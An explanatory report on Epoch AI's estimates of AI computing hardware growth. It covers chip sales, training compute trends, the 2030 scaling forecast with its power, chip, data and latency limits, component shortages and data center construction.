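# Epoch AI's evidence on physical limits to rapid growth in AI computing hardware

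## What Epoch AI measures and how fast each quantity grows

Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit research institute that has tracked and forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2021. It maintains public databases on AI models, chips, data centers and companies. Much of its work concerns hardware, because developers have improved their models largely by training them with more computing power. Industry has to manufacture the chips that provide this power, house them and supply them with electricity, so how fast it can do this affects how fast AI can advance. Epoch AI publishes its datasets and reports under its own name, but posts in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, represent only their authors' views.

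### Units and scale

Epoch AI measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train one model. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation a second without rest, they would need about two billion years to match it.

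Chips differ widely in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of chip shipments, converts a chip to H100e by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100 (8-bit is a compact number format common in AI work). Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. At its rated peak, an H100 performs about 2×10¹⁵ of these operations every second. Eight billion people, each doing one operation per second, would need almost three days to do that many.

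Epoch AI also measures the world's supply through compute sales, the computing power of the AI chips sold in a given quarter, and installed compute, the computing power of all AI chips in operation at a given date. The quarterly sales table that Epoch AI published in January 2026 adds up to about 3.9 million H100e for the third quarter of 2025. Installed compute had by then passed 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At full power, those chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* excludes the overheads of servers and buildings from that figure.

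### Growth rates

Training compute has grown fastest. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that the training compute of frontier language models (those among the five largest by training compute when published) had grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the largest training runs have grown roughly 10,000-fold.

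Compute sales have grown at about half that multiple, 2.5× a year, since 2024. They grew roughly 6× in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Epoch AI estimates that installed compute about tripled in 2025. The computing power added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that compute sales were doubling every seven months (90% confidence interval 6 to 8), based on growth of 3.3× a year (2.7× to 4.1×). In October its researchers Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported a doubling time of nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Most of the difference comes from the choice of starting date, not from a slowdown during 2026. The January figure comes from a single exponential trend fitted to all quarters since the beginning of 2022, which averages in the 2023 surge,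 while the October figure starts in 2024 and leaves the surge out.

The January table supports this. Quarterly sales rose nearly sixfold in a year, from about 0.09 million H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.53 million in the last quarter of 2023. They then grew 2.6× a year, from 0.92 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. Growth had therefore settled near its present rate well before Epoch AI published the seven-month figure. The longer trend is also slightly inflated because AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter the data only in 2024, when they supply about 25% of the total in their first quarter. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate minimal.

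It is less clear whether sales growth has slowed further since 2024. Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence of deceleration, but it is not statistically significant, so ordinary quarter-to-quarter noise could have produced it. The timing of chip releases could also explain it, because sales in H100e jump when a faster generation arrives and flatten before the next one. Nvidia has begun to ship its new Rubin chips, but Epoch AI points out that the company had booked no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

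### Why the stock ends up growing as fast as the sales

Installed compute tripled in 2025 although sales grew by less, because the existing stock was small compared with the year's new sales. In the January table, all the chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2024 amount to about 1.3 times 2024 sales, so if 2024 sales are set at 100, the stock at the end of that year is 130. The rows below apply the reported sales growth of 2.7× for 2025 and then hold growth at 2.5× a year, as an illustration, not a forecast.

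| Year | Sales in the year | Growth of sales | Stock at year end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | – | 130 | – |
| 2025 | 270 | 2.7× | 400 | 3.1× |
| 2026 | 675 | 2.5× | 1,075 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 1,688 | 2.5× | 2,763 | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 4,219 | 2.5× | 6,981 | 2.5× |

The stock grows faster than sales at first because the earlier surge left it small relative to new deliveries. The two growth rates then converge. If sales multiply by *g* every year, the stock equals the latest year's sales times (1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + …), which sums to *g*/(*g* − 1). Because this multiple is fixed, the stock also grows by a factor of *g* each year.

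When the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5× a year, three fifths of it is less than a year old, so getting more out of old chips or keeping them in service longer adds little. The stock's growth cannot speed up for long unless sales growth also speeds up, which depends on how much chip factories and their suppliers can produce.

### How one training run can outgrow world supply

If the compute used for a training run grows 5× a year while the total supply of compute grows 2.5× a year, each year's runs use a larger share of that supply. *Trends in AI* attributes the growth in training compute to more chips working in parallel, better chips and longer runs.

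Better chips account for a good deal of the growth in compute. Since 2023, the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 1.49× a year, in constant dollars. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If compute sales grow 2.5× a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49×, spending on chips must be growing about 1.7× a year. Better chips also raise world supply, which is measured in H100e and so includes their extra speed. They help a single run outgrow that supply only if its developer gets the newest chips before others do.

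The rest of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs and from using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3× to 1.5×), using 38 models with known or estimated durations. Dividing the 5× annual growth in training compute by 1.4 leaves growth of about 3.6× a year in the computing power used at any one time. The world's supply of computing power has grown by 2.5× a year, so the largest run's share of it has risen by about 1.4× a year.

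The share has had ample room to grow because it started small. Suppose the Grok 4 run lasted three months and its chips averaged a fifth of their rated 8-bit speed, a plausible allowance for idle time and wider number formats. The run would then have occupied about 160,000 H100e, or around 1% of the compute installed as of late 2025. At 1.4× growth a year, a 1% share would take about 13 years to reach 100%. It would take less than seven if runs stopped getting longer and developers kept up the 5× pace by adding chips alone. A developer would run out of its own chips long before either date, since even the largest companies control only part of the total.

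There is also an economic limit on how long training runs can usefully last. A developer that starts a long run is committed to the hardware and training methods available at the start, while competitors that start later can use better ones. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35× (an older series than the 1.49× above), together about 4.05×. A run that must finish on a given date and lasts *T* years therefore yields useful training proportional to *T* divided by 4.05 to the power *T*. Doubling a short run nearly doubles the yield, but beyond a certain length the disadvantage of starting earlier outweighs the extra training time. The yield peaks at *T* = 1/ln(4.05), or 0.71 years, which is the 8.6 months that Epoch AI reports as its median.

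On the current trend, frontier runs would reach this length of roughly nine months around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The interval is wide mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If that pace were 6× a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall below six months and runs would reach it sooner. The model also assumes that developers cannot upgrade during a run. Epoch AI thinks engineers can add new chips to a run in progress, which would make the limit less strict but not remove it. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

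### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes a different method for each designer. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the company's reported revenue from AI computing products, divides it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each portion by an estimated average price. It uses a similar method for AMD, which discloses less. For Google, it works from the accounts of Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, and estimates the price per chip from the cost of its parts and a profit margin of around 60%. For Amazon, it relies on satellite images and company statements about two large sites that together have about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, which it takes to be about half of the total. For Huawei, it combines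 outside analysts' counts, which differ widely. It settled on about 800,000 chips for 2025, compared with a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000.

Most of the resulting ranges extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The best check comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed shipments of 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, excluding China. The model by You and colleagues gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it was about 15% too low for Blackwell, the newer and faster generation. The Google estimates have been less stable. In January 2026 the team changed its assumptions about how quickly Google moves from one TPU generation to the next, and its estimate of total TPU computing power rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

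Errors of this size affect the estimated level of compute more than its growth rate. If Epoch AI overcounted every quarter by a fifth, the estimated doubling time would not change. An error would distort the growth trend only if it changed over time, which is most likely during transitions between chip generations, when the mix of models is hardest to judge. Cumulative sales also run somewhat ahead of installed compute because of the delay between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center.

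H100e may not capture what users care about, because it is based on the speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which leave out memory and the links between chips. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6×. So for running agents, the standard measure understates how quickly useful capacity is growing.

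The figures for training compute rest on different evidence. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of its training data, researchers can use a standard approximation of about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each unit of text. Otherwise they can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and an assumed rate of use. Both methods depend on what developers disclose, and the developers of the leading closed models, whose weights and designs are private, now disclose very little. The problem is worse for models released since early 2025, because developers have added large amounts of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, and seldom publish how much they used. The 5× trend therefore relies heavily on older models. If it has held since Grok 4 was released in July 2025, the largest run of late 2026 would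 be about ten times as large as Grok 4's, near 5×10²⁷ FLOP, but developers have published too little to confirm this.

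## How large a training run could be by 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, August 2024), Sevilla and colleagues estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. The largest runs then used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing about 4× a year. Six more years at that pace would produce a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. The report examined whether such a run would be technically feasible. It did not try to settle whether anyone would pay for it, though it estimated that the chips would cost around $200 billion.

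Epoch AI examined four constraints: electric power, chip production, training data and latency (unavoidable delays in the computation). For each uncertain input, such as the growth rate of US data center capacity, it chose low, middle and high values and fitted a probability distribution to them. A simulation then drew values from these distributions many times and calculated the largest run that each constraint would allow. Some draws were linked. For example, fast growth in chip production made fast growth in power more likely, because heavy investment would probably drive both. The lowest of the four limits determines how large a run could be. The ranges below are 80% confidence intervals.

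| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | A main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | Growth of US data center capacity |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | Growth of packaging and memory production |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | Value of images and video for training |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² | How far batches of data can grow |

### Power

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling raise the requirement to about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts for the whole cluster. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be about 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power requirement by a factor of 24: chips would become 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and runs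 would last 3 times as long. The run would therefore need roughly 200 times as much power as the Llama cluster, or a little under 6 gigawatts (GW).

The assumption that runs will last three times as long as Llama's may be wrong. Tripling its 72 days gives about seven months, which is still below the roughly nine months at which longer runs stop being worthwhile. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites recent reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. If runs in 2030 last no longer than Llama's, the power saving is a factor of 8 instead of 24, and a run of the same size needs about 17 GW.

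On the supply side, the 2024 estimate begins with about 40 GW of capacity in all US data centers, which grows 15% a year to about 90 GW by 2030. Non-AI demand grows 8% a year, from 37 GW to about 60 GW. This leaves 30 GW for AI, ten times the AI capacity at the end of 2023. Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company would control 33% of this and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which would therefore get about 8 GW, or 26% of AI capacity.

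The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to how fast total capacity grows. If it grew 10% a year, about 11 GW would remain for AI, and if it grew 20%, nearly 60 GW would. This sensitivity helps explain the report's range of 2 to 45 GW for one developer.

A developer would probably have to combine several sites to reach 8 GW, since Epoch AI expected the largest single campuses to have 1 to 5 GW. Distant sites can share a run because they need to exchange results only once per batch of data. Even over an 11,000 km fiber-optic loop, the signal's travel time would add only about 0.11 seconds to each exchange. The volume of data is a bigger constraint, because sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single 2024 network switch would take about five seconds. That would limit a 300-day run to 3×10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected faster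 equipment and many switches per link to let networks support at least 3×10²⁹ FLOP, so electricity remained the tighter limit.

The report's estimate of the power limit is conservative in two ways. It covers only the United States, although Epoch AI noted that Chinese providers had installed more than a terawatt of generating capacity in a decade. It also assumes that supply will grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. Developers could afford to pay for more, since power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030, but Epoch AI was unsure how quickly the grid could expand.

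### Chips

In 2024 the output of AI chips depended mainly on two late production steps, advanced packaging and the making of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, uses a packaging process called CoWoS to join processor and memory into a single unit. It planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts for HBM were similar. The supply of silicon wafers for the processors was less of a concern, because the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips.

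Epoch AI therefore assumed that the number of processors produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new processors would be 44% faster each year. The total computing power of the processors produced annually would then grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. Compute sales have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, which is within this range.

In the median projection, one developer could use 100 million H100e (range 20 million to 400 million) for a single run, enough for 9×10²⁹ FLOP. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need 16 to 20 million H100e operating for six months at 40% of their rated speed, so the chip estimate allowed a larger run than the power estimate.

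### The share one developer can get

Both estimates rely on the 26% share. Epoch AI based it on Google's share of the world's AI chips, which it thought was about a third at the start of 2024. It then subtracted a fifth of Google's chips for inference, the running of finished models for users. It reasoned that if serving last year's models takes as much compute as training them did, and training compute grows 4× a year, then serving takes one unit of compute for every four used for training, or a fifth of the total.

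Later evidence suggests that a single run gets much less. Owners of chips often rent them out, so ownership is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that inference has received 60% to 80% of compute where developers' allocations are known, and that individual frontier runs occupied about 2.5% of installed compute. Single runs get such small shares partly because of developers' choices, and a determined developer could use more of its chips to train one model.

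The difference may not matter much for chips. On the median projection, a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would take about 6% of the world's stock, a little over twice the recent share. It matters more for power, because 6 GW is a fifth of the 30 GW projected for all AI in the United States. A developer with a few percent of total capacity would fall far short of 6 GW unless that total outgrew the projection.

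### Data

The data ceiling is based on a rule that Hoffmann and colleagues derived in 2022 from many smaller training runs and then tested by training a model called Chinchilla. They found that, for a given amount of compute, a model performs best when trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a dataset of *D* tokens supports a run of 6 × *D* × *D*/20, or 0.3*D*², FLOP. Tripling the data allows a run nine times as large.

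In 2024 the largest known training datasets had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contained around 500 trillion, excluding duplicates. That would be enough for a run of about 8×10²⁸ FLOP, so text alone would not support 2×10²⁹. Images and video could add roughly 400 trillion tokens if each image or second of video counts as 22 tokens. That conversion is very uncertain, and Epoch AI considered values from 2 to 290. It also allowed for discarding low-quality data and training on the rest several times. Its final estimate was 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Because the FLOP that a dataset can support grows with the square of its size, this 50-fold range in tokens means a range of more than 2,000-fold in FLOP.

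The 20-to-1 rule is a simplification. Developers often train smaller models on more data than it recommends, because small models cost less to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same data would support only a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI also warned that sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, could use up the data at a tenth of the scale or less. Developers who ran short of data could train a larger model on the same data and accept a lower return on their compute.

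Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could remove the data limit altogether. Epoch AI calculated that generating such data for a new model might take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total compute. It left this option out of the forecast because the evidence was mixed and models trained heavily on their own output may get worse.

By 2025 Epoch AI had changed its position. *AI in 2030* describes two ways to keep scaling after developers use up public text, which Epoch AI thought could happen before 2027. One is to train on images and video, and the other is to use synthetic data. The change followed the spread of reinforcement learning, which turns a model's own attempts at problems into training data. To train R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to generate trillions of tokens. This works best where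 software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and how far the benefits extend to other work is uncertain. Still, human-written text no longer places a firm limit on training compute.

### Latency and data movement

Adding chips can speed up training only up to a point, because some steps have to wait for others. Each layer of a model takes the previous layer's output as its input. Training software also adjusts the parameters after each batch of data, and the next batch cannot start until it has finished. A run must therefore last at least as long as the delay per layer, times the number of layers, times the number of batches.

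Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, from November 2024, gives a worked example of how communication delays limit a three-month training run. Each layer needs at least four successive exchanges between chips per batch, at 9 microseconds each. A model with 120 layers therefore takes about 4.3 milliseconds per batch, so about 1.8 billion batches fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is about 7 quadrillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is the right amount of data for a model of almost 400 trillion parameters, which would take about 2×10³¹ FLOP to train. A larger run would not finish in time, however many chips the developer added.

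Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. The software uses each batch to estimate how to adjust the parameters. A larger batch makes the estimate more accurate, but beyond the critical batch size the gain is small and the extra computation is largely wasted. In the August forecast, Epoch AI assumed this size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. It started from 60 million tokens, a figure rumored for GPT-4, and allowed runs of up to nine months. It also included slower exchanges between servers, and arrived at 3×10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

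Well before that limit, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models the time chips spend both calculating and moving data. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *d* rows takes about 2*d*³ operations but only 3*d*² transfers to and from memory. When a developer spreads the work over more chips, each handles smaller tables, so calculation time shrinks faster than transfer time. For a three-month run on 2024 hardware, Epoch AI estimated that waiting for data would start to reduce efficiency at about 2×10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the size it had called feasible in August.

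The two results are compatible because the August latency estimate left out memory transfers. In a note to that report, Epoch AI said it expected memory transfers to be the tighter limit on current hardware. Runs above 2×10²⁸ FLOP remain possible, but each chip does less useful work, so the developer needs more chips and electricity, which makes the chip and power limits tighter.

Larger batches would also help. Shortly before the November article, Zhang and colleagues published measurements in which the critical batch size grew faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Using their formula, Epoch AI found that training would stay efficient up to about 3×10³⁰ FLOP. For a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, the formula implies batches of about 180 million tokens, three times the size rumored for GPT-4, and nobody has published evidence that the formula holds at that scale. Better hardware is less certain to help.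 The H100 calculates faster than its predecessor, the A100, but loses efficiency at a smaller training scale because Nvidia improved its memory and network connections less than its calculating speed.

### The combined estimate

Epoch AI concluded from the four ceilings that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. It judged power the constraint most likely to limit runs first, followed by chip production. That size is the middle of the power range on a logarithmic scale, so the forecast left a considerable chance that power would keep runs smaller.

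Epoch AI also thought power might be easier to expand than chip production. Many companies can build power plants, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010. Only a few manufacturers make advanced chips, and their new factories need large investments and specialized workers. A strong push to build power plants could therefore leave chips as the binding constraint.

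### Training runs since the forecast

At first, actual training runs exceeded the trend. Growth of 4× a year from August 2024 implied that the largest run by July 2025 would use about 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released that month, used nearly three times as much. Epoch AI estimates that training it cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Over three months, that would average about 140 megawatts, roughly a fortieth of the 6 gigawatts in the forecast.

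By December 2026 the 4× trend reaches about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI still lists no run larger than Grok 4's 5×10²⁶. Some leading models used much less compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply there pointed out that this statement doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

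A shortage of hardware does not explain the gap. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (December 2025) calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs a month. Each run takes about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could perform at least 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP in three months, more than twice the amount used to train Grok 4. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. That site could complete a run of about 5×10²⁷ FLOP, the size the 4× trend implies for that date, in little more than a month.

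Developers have instead put much of their compute to other uses. The 2024 forecast treated pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of existing data, as the main use of training compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods. According to the article, Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller competitors despite its record amount of pretraining data. If better methods can substitute for scale, the limits set by power and chips become less useful for predicting how large a run developers will attempt.

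Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* nevertheless projects that training compute will keep growing 4× to 5× a year, to about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. This projection only weakly supports the earlier forecast, because the report extends past trends and then looks for obstacles that might interrupt them. It names investment as the largest uncertainty. Its power estimate is also less favorable, at about 10 GW, whereas the earlier report estimated 6 GW for twice as much compute. The newer estimate is close to the 8.5 GW that the Llama calculation gives for 10²⁹ FLOP without assuming longer runs.

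If no training run has yet used more compute than Grok 4's, the largest run would have to grow about 3.8× a year to reach 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, and about 4.5× a year to reach 2×10²⁹.

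## Which physical inputs are scarce: chip components, power and data centers

In the 2024 forecast, power was the most likely limit on training runs, followed by chip production. Epoch AI has since tracked AI chip components and the data centers where companies install the chips. This newer evidence suggests that memory is scarcer than electricity, although difficulty getting power delays many individual projects in the United States.

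### The three components of an AI chip

An AI chip consists of a logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the advanced packaging that joins them. TSMC mounts dies and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon whose dense wiring carries far more data than an ordinary circuit board. A die can cover only about 850 square millimeters, so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large dies and eight stacks of HBM.

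Very few companies supply these components. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic and also does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. A chip requires all three components, so the scarcest one limits total output.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component the four leading US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) consume. The calculation has three steps:

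1. Epoch AI takes quarterly chip sales and shifts them back in time, because a chip uses up memory and packaging capacity about 8 weeks before its sale, and its logic wafer about 10 weeks before. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which TSMC cuts dozens of dies.) It also adds chips that companies had made but not yet sold.
2. It converts the chips into wafers, packaging capacity and memory, using each chip's specifications and allowing for defective units.
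3. It divides the result by world supply.

Epoch AI uses different kinds of evidence to estimate the supply of each component. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometer processes, the two most advanced used for AI chips, by an estimated price per wafer. For packaging, it uses analysts' reports of TSMC's monthly capacity. For HBM, it divides a supplier's revenue by its estimated market share and checks the result against published market totals of about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

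Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four designers took more than 90% of packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of advanced logic. The packaging share is good evidence of a shortage because it compares use with capacity, so a share near 100% means little capacity was idle. The HBM share compares purchases with total sales, so it doesn't show whether suppliers could have made more. There is other evidence of an HBM shortage, though. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

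### From packaging to memory, and perhaps to logic

Packaging was the first bottleneck. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%.

Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, partly because newer chips need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase. The shortage would have arrived sooner if China had remained a large customer. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese buyers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls largely closed that market.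 US designers bought the memory this freed up, and by late 2025 they were buying nearly the whole supply. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

Almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes into AI chips, so if Google outbids its rivals for it, Nvidia or another designer gets less. Total output grows only when suppliers add capacity. Logic wafers are different because the same kinds also go into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. AI chip designers can get more of them by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for TSMC to build a factory.

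AI designers use only 12% of advanced logic, so they seem to have plenty of room to do this, but the room is shrinking. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometer process, which supplied only about 1.4 million of the 3.8 million advanced wafers that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. If every AI chip made that year had used 3-nanometer wafers, the four designers would have needed almost a third of them. If their demand then doubled twice, it would exceed 2025's entire 3-nanometer output. TSMC is expanding, and its 3-nanometer output grew by about 80% in 2025, but Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

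Plausible errors in the estimates would not close the gap between logic, at a 12% share, and the other two components, at over 90%. Epoch AI's estimates of 3-nanometer output are only 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. It is less certain that memory is still the tightest input in late 2026, because the component data end in December 2025 and the claim depends on suppliers' order books and forecasts.

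### The dispute over power

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, forecasts how much power the largest training runs will need. Frontier runs in 2025 drew 100 to 150 megawatts (MW). The study projects 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

The forecast calculates the growth in power by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in run length and in energy efficiency. If compute grows 4× a year, runs lengthen by 26% and efficiency improves by 40%, power grows by 4/(1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3× a year. For the years to 2030, the study assumes compute growth of 4.2×, efficiency gains of 33% to 52% and run lengths growing by only 10% to 20%, because very long runs bring diminishing returns. Power would then grow 2.3× to 2.9× a year, compared with 2.2× historically. Over five years, the difference between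 2.2× and 2.9× compounds to a factor of almost four, which is why the range for 2030 is so wide.

These figures describe demand; EPRI did not model how much power suppliers could deliver to a training run. It estimated that all US AI data centers had about 5 GW in 2025 and could have more than 50 GW by 2030, compared with 30 GW in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. A 4 GW run would use 8% of 50 GW and a 16 GW run about a third, both well above the roughly 2.5% share that single runs have recently used.

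EPRI's starting figure of 5 GW looks low. Epoch AI multiplied the rated power of all AI chips sold through 2025 by 2.5 to account for servers, cooling and other equipment, and got about 30 GW worldwide. Even if only half of those chips were in the United States, they would need about 15 GW, three times EPRI's figure. The 30 GW estimate is probably somewhat too high, because some chips had not yet been installed. But if most of them are running, AI worldwide already has about as much power as the 2024 forecast allowed for all US AI in 2030.

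Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Their December 2025 newsletter article, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, is included in *AI energy use*, Epoch AI's collection of work on the subject. Full Metal Researcher's essay *The real bottleneck* cites the article and similarly argues that developers can add gas and solar power quickly, and that companies spending so much on chips will pay extra for reliable electricity.

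Solar power can grow quickly. According to Works in Progress, maximum solar output on Texas's main grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. But solar panels produce most at midday, and the midday price of power fell from 93% to 39% of the price in the most expensive hour. A data center that runs day and night would still need batteries or another source of power.

The existing grid also has spare capacity outside peak hours. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that it could serve 76 GW of new demand if those customers cut their use for 0.25% of the year, or about 22 hours. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* describes this as a way to add AI data centers without building power plants. The 76 GW would more than cover the 50 GW that EPRI projects, provided that developers can get connected.

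The strongest counter-evidence concerns grid connections. According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation. Transformers that once took 24 to 30 months to arrive now take four to five years, and the utility AEP Ohio has paused new data center connections. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that slow grid access leads many developers to consider running their own generators and batteries, but Hyperdimensional points out that gas turbines are also in short supply. Data centers face political resistance too. A headline in a Faster, Please! news roundup mentions lawsuits that call moratoria on data centers unconstitutional.

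An earlier think-tank paper, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, assumes rather than shows that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. Delayed projects do not prove this either, because developers propose far more data centers than they build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that half of the proposed sites above 100 MW will go ahead and that half of those will reach their planned power, so 25% of the proposed power would come into use.

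Large numbers of chips sitting idle for lack of electricity would be better evidence that power is the first limit on growth. Memory suppliers have sold out, which suggests that buyers expect to be able to power the chips they order. But there may be little power to spare. If installed compute grows 2.5× a year and energy efficiency improves 1.4×, the power required grows about 1.8× a year. At that rate, the worldwide requirement would rise from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to more than 50 GW at the end of 2026.

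### How fast companies build data centers

Epoch AI can check some of this growth with overhead imagery. Its *AI data centers* database covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. In late 2025, it covered 13 US sites that held about 15%.

Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much computing equipment it can hold. If the researchers know how many chips a site has, they use a more reliable method and multiply that number by the server power per chip. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

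A gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, though the sites in the first version of its database ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI measures from when workers begin to clear land to when the whole site, including cooling, passes 1 GW. It usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after workers complete the roof. The figure therefore excludes any time a company spends beforehand on finding land, obtaining permits and arranging a power supply. The database also excludes planned sites until construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, so projects that fail early do not affect the figure.

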